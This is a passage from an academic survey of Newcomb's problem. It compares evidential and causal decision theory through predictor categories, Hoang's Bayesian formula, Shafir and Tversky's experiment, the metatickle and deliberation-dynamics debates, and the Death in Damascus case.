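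Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know her category. This is hard to imagine if the categories depend on age or height, but easy if they depend on brain volume or a gene variant. She may know everything else, including the predictor's rule, the size of each category and how often its members take one box. The totals in the table still apply to her, so one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. The result is the same if she doesn't know the predictor's rule either, provided that the accuracy is 0.77 under every rule the predictor might be using.

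As with the rational profile, EDT still recommends one-boxing if she has only a good guess about her category. Even if she is 99% sure she belongs to the larger one, one-boxing is worth about $225,000 and two-boxing about $144,000.

Neal's condition for a genuine Newcomb problem is that, where B is everything the agent knows,

P(the prediction is right | A1, B) = P(the prediction is right | A2, B) = R

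or very nearly so. The agent who doesn't know her category meets this condition, and the philosophy student does not.

### When her choice is evidence about other people

Many agents will know their category but have little idea how its members choose. Even experts have been wrong about this. Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, quoted by Neal, was that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting two-boxing.

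For an agent who is unsure how people like her choose, her own choice is evidence about it. Neal isolates this effect in an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It surveys a sample of the population and fills the opaque box for all participants if most people take one box, or for none of them if most people take both. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. An agent who thinks these equally likely, and who regards herself as typical, can reason as follows. If the share is R, she takes one box with probability R. If it is 1 − R, she takes one box with probability 1 − R. So

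P(million | A1) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

and by the same reasoning P(million | A2) = 1 − R. Neal imagines the population as all adults in Toronto, with R = 0.8. One-boxing is then worth $800,000 according to EDT, and two-boxing $201,000.

The impersonal problem poses a serious difficulty for the evidential version of the temporal cutoff argument. The data contain nothing about the agent, and the predictor need not know that she exists. Her act is still evidence about the box, because she resembles the people in the survey. Similarly, a lifelong supporter of one party who finds herself drawn to another can suspect that the polls are moving, even though no pollster has ever called her.

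With several categories, the agent must first infer the habits of her category from her own choice, then infer the predictor's rule from those habits. Neal calculates the result for an agent who starts by treating all possible one-boxing rates as equally likely and then rules out those that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. If there are two categories of equal size, she should believe that the prediction is right with probability 0.7, whichever act she chooses. If one category contains 80% of people and the other 20%, the probability is about 0.72 for members of the larger category and 0.63 for members of the smaller one. Even for members of the smaller category, the expected payoff under EDT is about $631,000 for one-boxing and about $370,000 for two-boxing.

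If an agent has strong opinions about how people choose, her probability that the prediction is right can be further from R. In Neal's most lopsided example, she belongs to the 20% category and initially expects a one-boxing rate of 40% there and 28% in the larger category. She should then think the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both, because the million is probably there either way. The probability that it is there is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. This is the smallest difference in Neal's tables of such cases, but the expected value is $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one box.

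### Data that the agent cannot see

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, derives a formula for how much a predictor's extra data matter. The predictor has all the agent's data and more, and uses them to calculate a probability f that she will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin to put the million in the opaque box with probability f.

The agent doesn't know f, but she has some idea of what it might be. Let c be her average expectation for f, which is also her own probability that she will take one box, and let v be the variance of f around that average. For any particular f, she takes one box with probability f and the million is there with probability f. The coin toss is independent of her choice once f is given, so both happen with probability f². Averaged over the possible values of f, this is c² + v. Dividing by c, the probability that she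 takes one box, gives

P(million | A1) = c + v/c

and a similar calculation gives

P(million | A2) = c − v/(1 − c)

The difference between them is v / (c(1 − c)). EDT recommends one box when this is greater than 0.001, as before.

If this predictor used Neal's categories, f would be 0.05 for 80% of people and 0.55 for the other 20%, so c would be 0.15 and v would be 0.04. The million would then have a probability of 0.417 given one-boxing and 0.103 given two-boxing. The difference of 0.31 is smaller than the 0.54 that Neal's rule achieves with the same data, but still far above 0.001.

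If the predictor has no data beyond the agent's own, the agent already knows f, so v is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Hoang proves that additional data never lowers v, so the more the predictor knows that the agent doesn't, the stronger the case for taking one box. The predictor needn't know much more, since when c is 0.5, EDT recommends one box as long as the forecast typically differs from the agent's own estimate by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

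For Hoang, Newcomb's problem is about whether somebody else can predict the agent better than she can predict herself. This explains why the cutoff date seems important, since she keeps learning about herself after the predictor has stopped. But it also means that the formula doesn't quite cover her situation, because it assumes she has no data that the predictor lacks, and by the time she chooses, she has her recent deliberation.

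Hoang also considers an agent who has all the predictor's data and some of her own. This agent can work out the forecast, so she should take both boxes, provided that her choice gives her no evidence about how the coin landed. In the usual, intermediate case, the agent and the predictor each know things that the other doesn't. Hoang expects the same pattern in this case but leaves the proof as an open problem.

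### Knowledge that the predictor lacks

Neal works through examples of this intermediate kind. The agent might know something the predictor doesn't, such as that she has read Nozick's 1969 paper or that she has developed a headache while deliberating. Suppose the predictor uses two categories of equal size and is 70% accurate. A private trait divides each category into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. The agent knows these proportions and which groups she belongs to, but she has no idea how often people in any of the four groups take one box.

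She should believe that the prediction is right with probability 0.735 if she is in the majority, but only 0.562 if she is in the minority. The predictor's rule depends on how often everyone in her category takes one box, and the minority contributes only a fifth of that rate. If she is in the minority, her choice is good evidence about people who share her trait, but they have little influence on the forecast.

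Someone in the minority has good reason to think that the predictor is worse at predicting her than other people. EDT still recommends that she one-box, because one-boxing is worth 0.562 × $1,000,000, or $562,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.438 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $439,000. Her private knowledge has reduced the difference in the probability of the million from 0.4 to about 0.12, but EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the difference exceeds 0.001. By Neal's condition, she no longer faces a genuine Newcomb problem, since 0.562 is well below R. But EDT and CDT still give her different recommendations, so the failure of that condition is not enough for the temporal cutoff argument.

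A rarer trait would weaken the evidence further. If the difference keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to the size of the minority, EDT would start to recommend two boxes when one person in several hundred shared the trait. But this depends on the example's strong assumption that the choices of people without the trait give the agent no evidence about the choices of people with it, which would be an odd thing to believe about headaches. Neal also tries a more realistic model, in which the category and the private trait separately influence people's choices and the agent is unsure how common either is. In all the cases Neal reports for this model, the probability that the prediction is right stays between 0.64 and 0.74.

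Private knowledge makes no difference at all if it gives the agent no reason to treat her own group differently from the others. Neal states this as a symmetry condition. Take K categories of equal size, let q1 to qK be their unknown one-boxing rates, and let h be the agent's probability density for those rates before she learns the predictor's accuracy. The condition is that h stays the same when the rates move around the list in a circle:

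h(qt, …, qK, q1, …, qt−1) = h(q1, …, qK), for every t

Her uncertainty about how the predictor chooses among equally accurate rules must also be symmetric. Her probability that the prediction is right is then the same whichever category she is in, and since these probabilities must average to R, each equals R. If she doesn't know how large the categories are, her beliefs about their sizes must be symmetric too. Neal extends the result to private traits in the same way.

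The 80/20 example illustrates this. Suppose the agent knows that she has a headache but not whether headaches belong to the 80% or the 20%. Anyone is four times as likely to have the common trait as the rare one, so her probability that the prediction is right is

0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562 = 0.70

which is the predictor's usual accuracy. A private trait is a reason for doubt only if she has some evidence that it sets her apart.

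### A clever argument found after the cutoff

Neal considers an agent who, while deliberating, thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes. She doubts a predictor that knows only her category could have foreseen this, and her argument is certainly missing from its data. Neal answers that the predictor can keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits that are unusual elsewhere are common within them.

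Whether her doubt is justified depends on how other people respond to such arguments. Suppose that, in the table above, an argument like this occurs equally often to people in both categories, and that 2% of the people it occurs to in each category resist it and take one box. Among these people, choice is then unrelated to category. If an agent in this group doesn't know her own category, the probability that the million is in the box is 0.311 whichever act she considers, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

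Now suppose that 1% resist the argument in the larger category and 20% in the smaller one. Almost everyone who thinks of the argument still takes both boxes, but the few who resist it come mostly from the smaller category, where the million is always in the box. One-boxing is then worth about $857,000 and two-boxing about $285,000.

The agent needs to know whether people's responses to clever arguments vary with the traits the predictor uses. She can learn very little about that from the quality of the argument or from when she thought of it.

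### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave 40 people a small Newcomb problem of this type. The participants first answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. Box A contained 20 points, and Box B contained either 250 points or nothing. According to the instructions, 92% of the participants who had taken only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both.

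With these figures, the expected value under evidential decision theory (EDT) is 230 points for taking only Box B and 62.5 for taking both boxes. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only Box B.

The program did not exist. Neal reports that Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based on the participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But if a real program had been this accurate, EDT would still have recommended taking only Box B, with an expected 175 points against 92.5 for taking both boxes.

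In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed suggests that the experiment may not have posed a real Newcomb problem. The participants may have believed that the program worked by identifying what caused their initial inclinations. Since they could notice those inclinations themselves, the tickle defence would apply, and EDT would have recommended taking both boxes.

Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little reason to think the participants believed this. The instructions mentioned only an analysis of "the pattern of your preferences", which could just as well include how people end up choosing after some thought. Ahmed's suggestion also makes the result harder to explain, because it would mean that 65% of the participants made a choice that neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

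Neal has other doubts about the experiment. The stakes were around a dollar, so participants may not have cared much about the points or examined the program's record closely. They also had little time to deliberate, since the session took about 40 minutes. And there is no way to tell whether they thought the claimed accuracy applied to them in particular.

Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the outcome without actually believing that it can. They found similar behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where many people competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Their explanation assumes that only an act's effects can be a reason for choosing it, but a follower of EDT could take one box for the points without any magical thinking.

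The more recent experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* bear more directly on the cutoff. In the version where most people took both boxes, the instructions said that the predicting machine collected its information before the participant arrived. The version where most people took one box lacked that sentence. The sentence may not explain the different results, because the experiments differed in other ways too. The two-boxing group answered questions about all four possible outcomes, including those in which the machine was wrong, while the one-boxing group answered questions only about correct predictions. The paper gives more weight to the questions than to the sentence, because Shafir and Tversky's participants had read something similar and most of them still took one box.

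That study also asked people to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember what they had chosen. In the version with the extra sentence, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. A causal decision theorist would hope to have refused it, since the machine had made two million predictions without an error and people who refused the money were almost certainly rich. These two-boxers may not have distinguished a good choice from good news, or they may have thought their choice was no evidence about the million, as the evidential version of the temporal cutoff argument claims.

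### Neal's reasons for taking both boxes

Neal thinks that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories, because her act and the prediction are connected only through common causes that she is uncertain about. The condition on her knowledge guarantees that her act is still evidence of the prediction, with the full strength of R. Taking both boxes therefore gives her reason to expect an empty box, but it does not help to make the box empty, so Neal thinks that this expectation should not deter her.

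Neal argues for this by starting with the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that Susan should smoke, and changing the case one step at a time. In the first variation, the lesion affects people's decision rule instead of their desires. Everybody wants to smoke, but people with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT. The urge to smoke is then not evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining.

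Neal compares this to discovering that people who seem rational to you get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. Neal thinks you wouldn't try to avoid cancer by acting in a way you considered irrational, and that you should smoke for the same reason. A follower of EDT will find the comparison unfair, because she doesn't think abstaining is irrational.

For Neal, the impersonal Newcomb problem has the advantage of removing the best-known objection to two-boxing, "Why ain'cha rich?", which is that one-boxers usually leave with more money. In the impersonal problem, either everybody finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each group takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

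In the standard problem, one-boxers leave with more money on average than two-boxers. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which books they have read, which church they attend and whom they are related to. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but the agent doesn't know how it makes its predictions. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that for every way her choice might be connected to the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes if she knew that was the actual connection. She should therefore take both boxes even though she doesn't know what the connection is.

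The last step is an instance of the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you would prefer an option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. The principle does not hold in general under EDT, as the two-category example shows. In each category, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. An agent who doesn't know her category has to average over both, and EDT weights the categories differently for each act. The smaller category, where the million is always there, contains 73% of the one-boxers but only 11% of the two-boxers. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead by $539,000 overall, although it is behind by $1,000 in each category.

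CDT uses the same weights for both acts, 80% for the larger category and 20% for the smaller one, because the agent's choice does not move her from one category to the other. One-boxing is then worth about $311,000 and two-boxing about $312,000. The reason for keeping the weights the same is causal, and it does not require the agent to know her category or anything else that would screen off the prediction from her act.

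The philosopher John Pollock imagined a case in which the predictor relies on a gene and the agent can pay $500 to be tested for it. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without paying for the test. Neal agrees and adds that in the version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rules, EDT seems to recommend paying for a test and then smoking whatever it shows, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

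But whether EDT recommends paying depends on what paying is evidence of. Suppose that half of all people have each variant of the gene, that the million is in the box exactly when the agent has the one-boxing variant, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. If paying for the test is no evidence of which variant she has, then paying and taking both boxes is worth $500,500, compared with $900,000 for taking one box without the test, so EDT recommends refusing the test. If paying is as strong evidence of the one-boxing variant as taking one box would be, then paying and taking both boxes is worth $900,500, so EDT recommends paying. Neal stipulates that the offer comes only rarely and by luck, since frequent testing would spoil the predictor's data, so there is no record of which variant people who pay tend to have.

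Ahmed rejects Pollock's argument for a different reason. The agent's act is evidence of what is in the box only if she acts before the test. She therefore faces two different problems, and there is nothing wrong with taking one box before the test and both boxes after it. Insisting that the right choice must be the same in both cases assumes that only the causal facts matter, which a follower of EDT does not accept.

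## An agent who watches her own deliberation

In the 1980s, some philosophers argued that an agent who follows EDT will take both boxes if she monitors her own beliefs and desires well enough while she deliberates. Their argument is the most developed attempt to show that present deliberation screens off the prediction, as step 6 of the temporal cutoff argument requires. It depends only on how much the agent knows about herself, not on when the predictor's data end.

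### Eells's metatickle

An agent doesn't always have a tickle like Susan's urge to smoke, since a common cause may produce no feeling she could notice. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), held that EDT still gives the same advice as CDT in the supposed counterexamples, because a rational agent always knows what she believes and wants. This knowledge, called a metatickle, can take the place of the tickle.

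Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the agent knows this. Let C be the common cause and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps, which for Newcomb's problem are:

1. Given T, the common cause makes no further difference to the act: P(A1 | T, C) = P(A1 | T, not C).
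2. Independence is symmetric, so given T the act is no evidence about the common cause: P(C | A1, T) = P(C | A2, T).
3. The act was evidence about the prediction only because it was evidence about C. So P(S1 | A1, T) = P(S1 | A2, T).

An agent who knows T should then think the million equally likely whichever act she chooses, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The assumption behind the first step is the weak point, because a common cause could also influence which decision theory she follows, as with the persuasive gene. Eells thought this influence would be too small to matter, because her training and whatever else made her rational would overwhelm it. That is hard to believe when the predictor is trying to find out how people reason about Newcomb's problem.

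It is also unclear which beliefs and desires T describes. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for the million given that she takes one box, and 0.1 given that she takes both. She notices that these beliefs favor one-boxing. Once she knows this about herself, her act gives her no further evidence about the million, so two-boxing looks better. But her beliefs have now changed, and T describes her as she was before the change. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, considers this the most glaring gap in the argument.

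### Jeffrey's final attitudes

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, answered that the agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so those are the ones that matter. By then she practically knows what she will do, and she will learn almost nothing more about the prediction by doing it.

For a time, Jeffrey made this into a rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) explains that an option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the others on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. Suppose she has decided on one box, so the million has a probability of 0.9. If carrying out the decision gives no further evidence about whether the million is there, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. If she has decided on both boxes,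 the probability is 0.1 and the values are $100,000 and $101,000. Taking both boxes is worth more in each case, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

By 1983, Jeffrey had given up the rule because of an example from van Fraassen. In it, two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma each know that they might fail to carry out their decisions, and that when one slips, the other probably slips in the same way. The slips don't come from the prisoners' beliefs and desires, so no amount of self-knowledge screens off the correlation between one prisoner's slip and the other's.

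The same thing could happen with the boxes. Suppose the agent has decided to take both and thinks the million is there with probability 0.1. She will take one box by accident 2% of the time if the million is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the million is there is then about 0.18 if she takes one box and 0.10 if she takes both. EDT values taking one box at about $182,000 and taking both at about $100,000, so it again favors taking one.

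Eells accepted that the defence needs slips to be unrelated to the outcome. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common causes and decision theory*, restated the defence so that it rests on assumptions about rational deliberation rather than causes. They argued that if something pushes an agent towards the act that fits the outcome, however she deliberates, she shouldn't expect a theory of rational choice to help her. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replied that this is true only when the push makes her act inevitable. In the example above, she still does what she decided about 99% of the time, so it is worth deciding well.

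Ahmed's reply about lesions that act after the decision works better here. If the agent evaluates her possible decisions instead of her possible movements, correlated slips do little harm. But in the standard problem, her decision is itself strong evidence about what is in the box, so evaluating decisions leads her back to one-boxing.

### Skyrms's objection

Brian Skyrms asked whether an agent who follows EDT would ever reach the state of mind Eells and Jeffrey described. In Skyrms's model, she starts unsure what she will do. Thinking about the problem changes P(A2), her confidence that she will take both boxes. Her confidence is evidence about the prediction, so the expected values change too, and that changes her confidence again.

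In the model, P(A2) rises while V(A2) is greater than V(A1), falls while V(A2) is smaller, and stays constant while the two are equal. The agent treats the current expected values as her best estimate of the final ones, and she expects to choose whichever act ends up with the higher expected value.

If nothing else changed, she would become a one-boxer. With P(million | A1) at 0.9 and P(million | A2) at 0.1, the expected value of one-boxing stays $799,000 higher no matter how sure she becomes that she will one-box. Skyrms therefore granted Eells the metatickle argument's assumption that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

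Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2 × P(A2) × P(A1). It is then 0.8 when she is evenly divided and zero when she is certain. EDT favors one box whenever the gap is above 0.001, so her confidence moves as follows:

| P(A2) | Gap | Her confidence that she will take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | Rises |
| 0.03% | 0.001 | Stays put |
| 50% | 0.8 | Falls |
| 99.97% | 0.001 | Stays put |
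| 99.99% | 0.0003 | Rises |

An agent who starts out 50% sure that she will take both boxes moves towards taking one. Just before she is certain of taking one, the gap becomes so small that the extra $1,000 matters more, and she stops at 0.03%. This point is stable, because she returns to it if a stray thought pushes her slightly above or below it. The resting point at 99.97% is unstable, because a slight push in either direction moves her further from it. An agent who starts at 99.9% still ends up at 0.03%, and only one who starts above 99.97% becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

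The agent is almost sure that she will take one box, but she still has what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". At that point the two acts have the same expected value, so EDT permits either, but CDT does not permit taking one box. In Skyrms's model, the agent usually stops deliberating before her act ceases to be evidence, although Eells and Jeffrey had assumed that deliberation would bring her to that point.

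### The urgency to act

Eells replied by changing the rule for how the agent's deliberation proceeds. An agent who has to choose soon has a reason not to remain undecided, and that reason gets stronger as the deadline approaches. Eells argued that this urgency would move her past Skyrms's resting point to two-boxing.

Huttegger has two objections. First, an agent's dislike of dithering is not part of her preferences about the boxes, so Eells has replaced EDT with a new theory instead of showing that EDT agrees with CDT. Second, it is unclear why urgency should favor taking two boxes. The second objection seems more damaging, because an agent who is 99.97% sure that she will take one box, and who wants to finish deliberating, would most naturally take one box.

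### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule of motion but drops the assumption that the gap depends on how certain the agent is. In Skyrms's model, her act stops being evidence only when she is sure what she will do. Huttegger points out that an agent could know everything relevant about her own beliefs and desires and still be undecided. Her act would then be no evidence about the box, even though she didn't yet know what she would do.

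The new model therefore tracks three quantities separately: P(A2), P(million | A1) and P(million | A2). The first follows Skyrms's rule. The other two follow what Huttegger calls the independence dynamics:

- While P(million | A1) is the larger, it falls and P(million | A2) rises.
- While P(million | A1) is the smaller, it rises and P(million | A2) falls.
- Once they are equal, they stay equal.

If the gap keeps closing, it must eventually fall below 0.001. From then on, two-boxing has the higher expected value, and P(A2) rises until the agent is certain that she will take both boxes. This happens wherever she starts, except in some technical cases where she is already certain. Khan reaches the same result geometrically. The states in which the agent is indifferent form a plane parallel to the states in which her act is no evidence about the prediction, and these no-evidence states lie on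 the two-boxing side. Any route that reaches them therefore ends in two-boxing.

Skyrms's resting point disappears because the agent keeps learning about herself even when the two acts look equally good. Huttegger asks why a rational person should stop thinking at that point, when her act is still correlated with the prediction and more thought might reveal why. Even if she did stop, the slightest further weakening of that correlation would start to move her towards taking both boxes.

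### A path that turns back

The rates in this example are invented, but they satisfy Huttegger's conditions. The agent starts out equally inclined to take one box or both, with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap between them halves every minute. The logarithm of her odds of taking both boxes changes at a rate proportional to V(A2) − V(A1), one unit a minute for every $400,000.

| Time | P(million given A1) | P(million given A2) | Advantage of one-boxing | P(A2) |
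|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.100 | $799,000 | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 0.600 | 0.400 | $199,000 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 0.513 | 0.488 | $24,000 | 6% |
| 9.6 minutes | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $0 | 5% |
| 6 hours | 0.500 | 0.500 | −$1,000 | 12% |
| 19 hours | 0.500 | 0.500 | −$1,000 | 50% |
| 2 days | 0.500 | 0.500 | −$1,000 | 99% |

For almost ten minutes she becomes more and more confident that she will take one box. Then her confidence starts to fall, as Huttegger's result requires, but it takes most of a day to return to its starting level. A difference of up to $799,000 pushed her towards one box, while the difference pushing her back is never more than $1,000. If she had to choose after six hours, she would probably still take one box.

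A rule that responded only to which act was ahead, and not to how far, would reverse her inclination much faster. Huttegger's result also assumes an ideal agent who can deliberate for as long as she needs without losing anything by it. The result concerns where deliberation ends, so it doesn't show what an agent with limited time will do.

In this example, the agent finishes with even odds on the million. Huttegger explains that this comes from requiring the two probabilities to add up to one. Without that requirement, she still ends up certain of two-boxing, but her final probability for the million depends on the details and can take any value. In one version, which Huttegger offers only as an illustration, it falls to zero. She is then certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty, so she compares $0 with $1,000.

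That version may be the most natural one. If everyone who deliberates in this ideal way ends up taking both boxes, a predictor who recognizes such people will leave the opaque box empty every time. They could work this out too, which would give an agent who follows EDT a strange reason to stop thinking early. Before she has learned anything about herself, she can compare people who stop after five minutes and take one box with people who carry on to the end and take both. If the predictor is right about 90% of each group, stopping has an expected payoff of $900,000 and carrying on $101,000. Huttegger's model doesn't include this comparison because it doesn't treat continuing to think as an act.

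### Whether the gap has to close

Huttegger assumes that the gap closes. The independence dynamics make precise what Eells and Jeffrey expected self-knowledge to do, and the model shows that two-boxing follows if they were right. To show that they were right, we also need an account of what the agent learns.

In the earlier table of agents with rational profiles, the million had a probability of 0.9 for agents whose deliberation favored one box and 0.1 for those whose deliberation favored both, and 1% of agents did the opposite of what they had concluded. Suppose one of these agents is still deliberating. If she thinks her deliberation is equally likely to favor one box or both, the gap between P(million | A1) and P(million | A2) is 0.78. If she is 99% sure it will favor one box, the gap is 0.40, and if she is 99.9% sure, it is 0.07. The gap drops to 0.001 only when she is about 99.999% sure.

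So Skyrms's assumption can be derived here, because agents sometimes slip. The surer she is that she will conclude in favor of one box, the more likely it is that taking both would be an accident, and an accident is no evidence about her profile. If nobody ever slipped, the gap would stay at 0.8 until she was completely certain, and then P(million | A2) would be undefined, because she would be conditioning on an act she was certain she wouldn't perform.

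Huttegger's assumption can't be derived in the same way. Nothing in the table closes the gap for an agent who remains evenly divided. She would have to discover her profile, perhaps by noticing which arguments she finds attractive, and even a good guess would leave the gap well above 0.001.

Huttegger agrees that the gap need not always close. Deliberation might repeat itself without producing anything new. There might also be evidence that deliberation can't reach, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. She may then take one box, unless she learns enough to bring the gap below 0.001.

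This second exception applies to much of Newcomb's problem. Hoang takes the problem to be about a predictor who knows the agent better than she knows herself. Huttegger responds that such an agent is in a peculiar position. In Huttegger's terms, an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she accepts. If she knows all of these and her act is still evidence about the box, something else must be influencing her choice. EDT and CDT therefore disagree only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

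That describes a person with a hidden compulsion quite well, but it doesn't obviously describe someone who has an hour to think, reasons to a conclusion and acts on it. She may not know in advance what she will conclude, though a predictor who has read everything she has written can guess fairly well. Only an ideal agent, who sees at once which act her beliefs and desires support, would learn nothing from her own conclusion.

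David Lewis made a similar complaint about Eells's original argument. He accepted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he objected that a partly rational agent can, and that she also needs advice. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also makes heavy demands, such as identifying all the relevant causal relationships. This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't help an ordinary person who uses the temporal cutoff argument, because she needs her own deliberation to screen off the prediction, and she lacks an ideal agent's self-knowledge.

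In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey suggested the stronger view that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, though others may take it as a sign of the past. If so, nobody who regards her act as under her control could treat it as evidence about the box. Huttegger claims independence only for agents who act with integrity.

### Noonan's committed two-boxer

Noonan (2015), in *Two-boxing is irrational*, also divides the game into two stages, but places the division at the moment when the agent forms a view about what she will do. Noonan argues that once she has decided to take both boxes, she can't say what her aim is in doing so.

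An agent who takes both boxes can say only that she wants more than she *would* get if she took one. She can't say that she is aiming to get the most money, because she expects about $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1 million if she takes one. Noonan accepts that people can have aims involving "would". A negotiator, for example, might want to make more than a rival would have made in the same position. If the rival would have made $1 million, the negotiator has a plain aim, to make more than $1 million, and so has a reason to reject an easy deal worth $900,000. Noonan holds that an aim involving "would" can justify an act only by producing a plain aim in this way.

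The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so she would get nothing by taking it alone. This gives her the simple aim of getting more than nothing. But she still believes that if she does take one box, she will get a million, so one-boxing would serve that aim too. The one-boxer doesn't have this problem, because her aim is to get a million and she doesn't expect to achieve it by taking both boxes.

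The argument needs P(million | A1) to stay high after the agent has decided to take both boxes. Noonan holds that this probability becomes undefined if she is certain of what she will do, and otherwise stays as high as before. This contradicts Skyrms's assumption about the gap. In the example with slips, an agent who is 99% sure that she will conclude in favour of both boxes gives the million a probability of 0.5 conditional on taking only one. As she approaches certainty, the figure falls towards 0.1, because taking one box would almost certainly be an accident. Without slips, it stays at 0.9 and Noonan is right. So the premise holds if she would see taking one box as a change of mind, but not if she would see it as an accident.

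A follower of CDT can accept the premise and reject the principle, as Noonan acknowledges. The business example gives the principle little support. A deal causes the profit it brings, so what the negotiator will make is the same as what the negotiator would make. In Newcomb's problem they differ, and the two theories disagree about whether what the agent would make can then be enough of a reason for a choice.

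### Problems without a dominant act

Even if deliberation did make the million equally likely whether the agent takes one box or two, EDT and CDT would agree about Newcomb's problem only because two-boxing is dominant there. The agent wouldn't need to know how likely the million is, since two-boxing would be better at any probability.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem lacks this feature. Someone at the movies wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The theater flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is some left. This person is highly suggestible and expects to go to the lobby only if the signal influences them, so going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn. EDT therefore recommends going, while CDT recommends staying.

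Suppose the moviegoer deliberates as Eells proposed. EDT favors going, so the moviegoer expects to go and becomes confident that there is popcorn, treating the result of a calculation as if it were the effect of a signal on the screen. The act may eventually provide no further evidence of popcorn, but by then the moviegoer is convinced and goes to the lobby, so EDT still gives what Sobel considers the wrong answer.

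Khan extends Huttegger's model to another problem of this kind, Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into the debate. Death, a reliable predictor, has an appointment with a woman named Tereza tomorrow and has already chosen Damascus or Aleppo as the place. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she survives only if she isn't where Death is. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1.

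| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

Whichever city she decides on, her decision is evidence that Death will be there, so the other looks safer, and CDT leaves her going back and forth. In Joyce's version of CDT, which includes deliberation, she settles on fleeing with a probability a little below one half. Simple EDT recommends staying if Death predicts both choices equally well, because she will probably die either way and might as well save the cost of the journey.

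Let p be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and q the probability that Death is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing 9(1 − q) − q, so the advantage of fleeing is

9 − 10(p + q)

Khan supposes that p and q move towards each other at the same speed, which seems fairer than moving only one of them. Their sum then stays constant, and so does the advantage of fleeing. If Death is right 99% of the time about both choices, p is 0.01 and q is 0.99. Fleeing is worse by 1 at the start and still worse by 1 when both probabilities have reached 0.5, so Tereza stays. If Death is right about only 80% of people who flee, q is 0.80, the sum is 0.81, and fleeing is better by 0.9 throughout.

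Her self-examination therefore leaves EDT's original advice unchanged. For her to reach the answer that Joyce's version of CDT gives, p and q would have to move at different rates that happened to bring her to independence at exactly the right level of confidence, unless she had started at that level with p and q already adding up to 0.9. Khan concludes that agreement between the two theories would be contrived here, whereas in Newcomb's problem it follows from any process that closes the gap.

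## A coin tossed after the prediction

Tereza would do better to toss a coin. If she stays on heads and flees on tails, and Death can't foresee how the coin will land, she has an even chance of survival whichever city Death has chosen. With the payoffs above, tossing is worth 4.5 to her, whereas staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9 if Death is right 99% of the time. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that, in its own version of the story, EDT also recommends using a coin that Death can't predict.

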